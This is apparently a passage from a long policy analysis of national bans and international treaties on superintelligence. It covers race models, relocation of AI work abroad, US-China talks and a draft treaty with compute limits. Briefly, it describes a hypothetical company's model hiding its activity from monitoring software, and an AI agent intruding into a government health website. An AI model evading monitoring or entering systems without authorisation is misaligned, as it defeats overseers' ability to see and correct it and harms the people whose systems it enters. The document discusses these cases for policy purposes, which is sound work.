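Two of the model's assumptions matter for a ban. Teams can choose how careful to be but can't agree to stop, and no disaster is worse than losing to a bitter enemy. If a disaster could kill everyone, the second assumption makes racing look too attractive.

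### Newer models that include a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. In its model, two states each choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can far exceed the value of a safe win. The paper's formulas give two thresholds when the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to.

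When one state is ahead, it may pause because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the weaker state races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. A ban in the leading country could therefore encourage a rival that would otherwise be too far behind to race.

According to the preprint, governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a joint pause more likely. Its evidence on governments comes mainly from 2023 and 2024 and includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

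*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, has nearly the same two cases as the model above. It compares what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone with the harm riskier AI does to both countries. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 0, and a cautious country has a 10% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, a gain worth 4. Both countries accelerate if the harm to each is 3, while mutual caution is stable if it is 5.

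RAND's researchers also let the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development pays well in the meantime, because a country that breaks the arrangement gives up more future income. But this works only if that country's rival can detect the breach.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that because both sides suffer the same catastrophe, the danger doesn't affect their decision to race. RAND's model gives a similar result once one country has accelerated. The shared harm is then the same whether or not the other country accelerates too, so the other country always does better by accelerating.

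In the two-country model, the danger cancels only partly, because a second racer raises it from q to p. If it rose from 8% to 14%, a country would do better to hold back even against a racer, scoring −8 instead of −9. The argument therefore depends on how much danger an additional racer adds, which nobody has measured.

Other researchers think governments underestimate the dangers of racing. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman start from the usual assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, if so, a race would also raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They see a problem of trust between states, as in the high-risk case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponents more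 likely to race, so it can't treat their behaviour as fixed. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also leave less time for safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two AI firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, only restraint is stable, and at intermediate levels either can last. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, but harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

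Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. Real developers constantly revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for disclosure laws. It suggests that a law like California's would encourage more restraint if rivals, as well as state officials, learned what a company was running internally.

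### How long a leader could pause alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how long a leading country could stop before its rival overtook it. In its scenario, which is not a forecast, the follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

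If neither country pauses, the chance of a global catastrophe in the scenario is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, reduces it to 29%. A joint pause of the same length reduces it to 27%, so the leader gets almost all the benefit of a 12-month pause by acting alone. If the leader paused alone for any longer, the follower would overtake it. A joint pause could continue, and 24 months would reduce the chance to 7%.

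These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first country has safely developed AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each country must make that transition separately, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. The scenario also assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. A leader's restraint would be less risky for the world if its rival were equally careful.

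Some national rules could increase the global danger. In Gan's scenario, a monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own development safer but slows it mostly near the end, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. A legislature that wanted to slow development would therefore have to consider both the timing and the length of the delay.

A national law has an advantage over a single company's promise because it binds all the developers in a country. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three competing companies that go from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. Under a common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan argues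 that the White House Accord would not slow the race because it requires audits but sets no limit on speed.

### Would developers move abroad?

A ban would achieve less if companies could take the same work to a country without one. A finished model is easy to move, because even one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Training the next model is harder to move. The invented company that automates its own research uses 100,000 chips, which would need roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, including servers and cooling. Few places have that much spare power and a suitable building. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are plausible destinations because they are building very large data centres and had no AI-specific laws in 2025.

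Export controls on chips have already led some AI training to move across borders. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of data, to train a model on Nvidia chips that American rules made hard to get in China. The engineers needed to stay only briefly, which suggests that a company could move its computing abroad without moving most of its researchers.

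Companies respond to tax and data rules in a similar way, often by moving profits or contracts on paper. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. Shortly before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook arranged to move about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one. Its European users stayed under the Irish company because Facebook wanted to keep serving them. The comparison is imperfect, since a company can't move a training run by changing a contract, but it suggests that a ban should cover whoever directs and pays for the work, as well as the computers' location.

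How easily a company could leave depends on which country passes the law. Google already has a head office and data centres in the United States, so it could move its London research to California at modest cost. The British bill would not cover work done wholly abroad. Some researchers might refuse to go, but the project could continue without them.

Relocation is a much weaker objection to a ban in the United States than to one in Britain, because American developers would find their country's ban much harder to escape. The United States can apply export controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, which would limit what a company could buy after moving abroad. Congress could also forbid Americans to work on superintelligence anywhere. Rules issued in October 2022 set a precedent by barring Americans from helping China make advanced chips without a licence. Within days,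 the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from a leading Chinese memory-chip maker. Developers could still hire foreign researchers, and a friendly government might resist American pressure.

### Arguments for acting first

The best argument for acting first applies when the risk is high and each country would hold back from developing superintelligence if it trusted the other to do the same. One country has to commit credibly first, and a criminal law that also binds its own government is a better way to do that than a speech because it is harder to fake.

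Critics reply that a country which has already stopped has nothing left to offer in negotiations. It could keep some bargaining power by making its ban temporary, for example by having it expire after a year unless the rival had passed one too. In Gan's scenario, the leader could manage a one-year ban, but only just. A rival that expected the ban to expire might wait, so the country would need other ways to pressure it.

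A first law also gives other legislatures a text to copy. New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's frontier law, and the Brazilian and Colombian bills drew on the EU's AI Act. But those rules let companies continue their main business, so their spread doesn't show that other countries would copy a prohibition.

A country with a large market can also offer access to it in return for restraint. In the low-risk case, a rival gains 3 points by racing alone (8 instead of 5), so losing trade worth more than that would remove the temptation. Companies do change their products to keep a market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy information and an age check. But adding an age check is a much smaller concession than abandoning superintelligence,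 and a military project has no customers to lose.

ControlAI's British draft leaves this pressure to a future treaty. Until then, it requires the Home Secretary to discuss the risks with the other Five Eyes countries: the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It lets the Home Secretary decide whether to hold talks with China, although a ban without China would leave the main rivalry unresolved.

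### Arguments against acting first

The usual objection to a ban by one country is that its rivals would gain. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think-tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argued that a ban by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, which the company's chief executive had announced in September 2025, about a month before campaigners called for a prohibition. The announcement is evidence that at least one Chinese company intends to compete. But Alibaba made it while the United States was still allowing development, so it doesn't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States stopped.

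A more serious version of the objection is that the world may be less safe if a careful country stops and a careless one carries on. Suppose that in the low-risk case the rival takes fewer precautions once it is alone in the lead, giving its project a 6% chance of catastrophe. The first country's ban would then raise the risk from 4% to 6%. Supporters of a ban can reply that the careless country would also progress more slowly, because it could no longer copy the leader. Gan's scenario supports this reply for about a year.

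Opponents also fear losing influence. A country without advanced developers may have less say in technical standards and fewer experts who understand the newest systems. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, makes this argument, saying Britain can reduce the risks only by building the technology at home. But Britain could ban superintelligence and still develop less capable AI and employ the experts who test foreign models. Its influence over companies in California would probably depend more on its access to their models and on whether they wanted to sell in Britain.

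Most countries with no frontier developer would lose little by acting first, but they would also achieve little. The Netherlands and Taiwan are exceptions because they export chipmaking machines and advanced chips, respectively. If the Dutch government allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines only to chipmakers whose customers had renounced superintelligence, the rule would affect developers in both the United States and China. The Netherlands would also risk retaliation from both countries, and developers could keep using their existing chips for years.

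## What international talks and treaties cover

A government that hesitates to act alone could look to an agreement with other states, but searches up to early December 2026 found none that limits how capable an AI system may become. States have written one treaty on AI and issued many joint declarations, and the United States and China have begun to talk about AI incidents.

### The Council of Europe's convention

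The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and, under President Biden, the United States have signed it, but China has not. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. That had not happened by the end of 2025, but it may have since.

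Even if it were in force, the convention would hardly affect a superintelligence project. Its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures. A state need not apply the convention to work that protects its national security. The convention excludes national defence, and it also excludes research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights. The invented company that automates its own research could therefore train its model and use it for AI research in a country that had ratified the convention, and that country would probably have no duty to intervene.

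One clause comes slightly closer to a rule on superintelligence. It requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. A government that feared human extinction could cite this clause to support a ban. But states only have to make the assessment, and the clause covers how people use AI, not what they build.

### The United Nations and the AI summits

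In August 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks but is not allowed to prescribe policy. When the General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The resolution scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

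A panel that can't recommend a ban may still make one more likely. For example, the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. The dialogue also gives a say to countries left out of the other main AI initiatives.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on frontier AI. Mewies and Jackson, in *The AI Safety Summit*, list the recognition of serious and even catastrophic harm among the declaration's main messages, but it created no duties. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific, voluntary promise. Each would set the level at which risks from its models became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. A law with the same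 content, and an official to enforce it, could amount to a superintelligence rule.

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes how governments shifted their focus in 2025 from safety to innovation, national self-reliance and competition. Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit that February. In June the G7, which had earlier produced a voluntary code for AI developers, issued a statement mainly about prosperity.

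### What the United States and China have agreed

The Biden administration held talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. In September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI for the first time in these talks, in New York, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

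President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington soon afterwards and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI. China's foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue and said its subject was the risks and benefits of AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

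It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Searches up to early December found no report that officials had met.

Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI start major military action by itself, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements released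 after the talks. China's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article adds that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands.

The Shenzhen understanding covers who gives the order but doesn't address how capable the AI adviser is. Suppose a general approved every plan a superintelligence proposed without being able to follow its reasoning. A human would be involved each time, as Bessent's words require, but people would have lost control in practice. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide how much human participation is enough and which operations count as major.

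### Why the incident channel depends on domestic law

The incident channel could be useful sooner. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. It is unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. A quick warning might prevent retaliation. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

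A government can only tell other governments about incidents it knows of. OpenAI recorded its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare website at least 29 days before it told Australia, and no federal law required it to tell the US government. If the agent had entered a Chinese hospital network instead, Chinese officials might have found the intruder before the White House heard of it. To make the channel reliable, each country would need a law requiring its developers to report such incidents within hours or days.

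Some Chinese commentators want the dialogue to settle these details. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* includes an agenda from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The two countries would first agree what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if someone failed to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could act before the federal government.

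Few experts expect much more than this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The AI Security Institute's letter

Britain has the most ambitious plan for an agreement among large powers. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI, according to *JK pirmininkaujant G20 bus dirbama prie DI saugumo standartų* on the Lithuanian site Diena.lt. On 30 November he gave MPs his reasons and read them part of a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

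HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, which carries a Reuters report, contains the longest extracts from what AISI wrote. AISI wrote that developers increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had therefore come much closer in recent months. It forecast that AI might outpace human control, but qualified this with the words "though remain highly uncertain". It also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

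AISI is uncertain about its forecast, but its statement about safety techniques describes current evidence and would be a reason for caution even if progress were slow. Neither statement shows that people will lose control, and a reader can't check the forecast from the extracts, which contain no probabilities or dates. AISI has tested many unreleased models, so its judgement deserves more weight than most. Burnham went somewhat further than the letter when he said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

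### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

10 Downing Street describes four guardrails for the Manchester Compact, which Burnham hopes the G20 will agree in November 2027:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
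4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail is the most relevant to superintelligence. The invented company would fail it in August, when staff discovered that the model had been hiding activity from the monitoring software. Burnham has not said whether he means a strict version, which would require the company to stop until people could see what the model was doing, or a weak one, which would let the company continue after writing a plan.

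The second and third guardrails would require changes to British law, which doesn't make developers report incidents or give AISI a right to see their models. Burnham would be asking other governments to impose duties that Britain doesn't yet impose on its own developers. He could improve his position by legislating at home before the summit.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards, as proposals for discussion, before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026. If the standards included a test for whether a model evades monitoring, a legislature could later make that test compulsory, and inspectors in different countries would at least measure the same thing. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries, which could be valuable to governments with no experts of their own. He accepted that the world couldn't wait until November 2027 to act. Andrew Bailey, the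 governor of the Bank of England, has separately called for more international cooperation on testing new models, Cyprus Mail reports.

The G20 has the right members for such an agreement, since they include the United States, China and the EU. But it works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations are political statements, not treaties. Its 2019 principles on AI are non-binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in those on AI governance. Turobov takes this as a sign that cooperation can last. The wording is weak evidence, because diplomats choose conciliatory words for joint texts, and several of the same governments were competing for chips and researchers at the time.

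### What Washington and Beijing say they want

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI and would not allow it. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it needs careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes the speech at length.

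Trump had dismissed guardrails in September, but on the day of the speech he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They had not discussed what "minimum" meant. His remarks are consistent if he will accept an informal understanding with China but not binding rules that apply to everyone. In that case, Britain could hope for an American signature on a general declaration in Manchester but would struggle to get one on a treaty with inspections.

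Chinese statements are more supportive of international rules. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July he had called for a "symphony of international cooperation" and offered to help developing countries build up their AI. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

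None of these statements proposes a limit on capability. Xi's support for open-source AI could make a limit harder to enforce, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. The two governments are also still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent had warned on 10 November that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

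### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a detailed draft of an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would halt dangerous AI development until it could continue safely, though people could keep using today's AI.

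The draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Somebody with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore do small experiments, but would need years for a forbidden training run.

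Because better algorithms would let developers do more with less compute, the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. These research limits are its most intrusive part. Research is harder to inspect than chips, since an idea for a better training method may exist only in a researcher's head.

### From a promise between states to a rule for companies

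Suppose Britain ratified this draft without passing any new law, and the invented company then trained its model in Britain with 2 × 10^26 operations, 200 times the limit. The company would have broken no law, even though Britain would have broken its promise to the other states, because a treaty binds states, and British courts don't enforce one against a company unless Parliament has put it into a statute. American courts likewise refuse to enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In some countries, such as the Netherlands, certain treaty provisions take effect directly, but prosecutors still normally need a criminal statute.

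Parliament would first have to turn the limit into a duty on whoever trains the model, and then authorise inspection. A foreign inspector who walked into a private data centre without permission would be trespassing, and the treaty would be no defence. A company might let inspectors in voluntarily, but one with something to hide would refuse.

Inspectors would also need records of how many chips each cloud customer rents and for how long. A cloud provider has this information, but its contracts and data protection law may prevent it from sharing it with a foreign body. A statute could require the provider to keep the records and allow it to share them. Finally, somebody has to punish breaches. An international agency can report a country to the other members, which can impose sanctions, but it can't fine the company or imprison its directors. A national court can do so if the legislature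 has created an offence.

The table sorts some of the draft's main duties by what governments could do without new legislation.

| Duty in the draft | What a government could do under present law | What would need a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the state's own projects below the limit | Nearly any government could instruct its ministries and armed forces | Making the limit outlast a change of government |
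| Gather and share information on dangerous projects | Nearly any government could share public information; those with intelligence services could do more | Usually nothing |
| Keep chips from states outside the agreement | Governments with export controls on chips could refuse licences | Export controls where none exist |
| Find and monitor private groups of chips | Most could only ask; President Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand reports on large ones | A duty to declare chips and move them to monitored sites |
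| Stop private training above the limit | Very little in most countries | A prohibition with penalties |
| Stop private research towards superintelligence | Very little in most countries | A ban, which in the United States would also face free-speech challenges |
| Admit inspectors to private data centres | Most would need the owner's consent | A right of entry |

A willing government could carry out the first two duties immediately, and perhaps the third. The others concern private companies, which do nearly all frontier development. China's government might stop a project through informal pressure, but other states would then find it hard to tell whether it had.

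Abiri's article in Caixin proposes that the American and Chinese governments take a more modest next step and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. These talks would also end in national rules, because neither government can instruct the other's companies.

### Can the treaty come first?

Countries can negotiate a treaty before they have their own laws on its subject, and the treaty can then require them to pass those laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Article VII requires each member to prohibit anyone on its territory from doing what the convention bans, and to make it a crime. Britain signed in 1993, passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996 and ratified the convention that year. Many countries that had never made a chemical weapon also passed laws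 because they had joined.

This is a strong argument for starting talks on superintelligence now. Legislators may also find it easier to restrict their own companies when rival countries have promised to do the same, so a treaty could help pass national laws that would otherwise fail. The British bill to ban superintelligence takes this into account by requiring the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban.

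But the convention also ran into many problems between signature and enforcement. Negotiators began work on it at the UN's disarmament forum in Geneva in 1980, and it took effect only in April 1997. In the early 2020s, dozens of its 193 members still had incomplete implementing laws or none. The United States ratified it days before it took effect, but Congress didn't pass the implementing act until October 1998. That act lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. American companies' declarations about their chemical plants reached the inspectors in 2000, about three years late.
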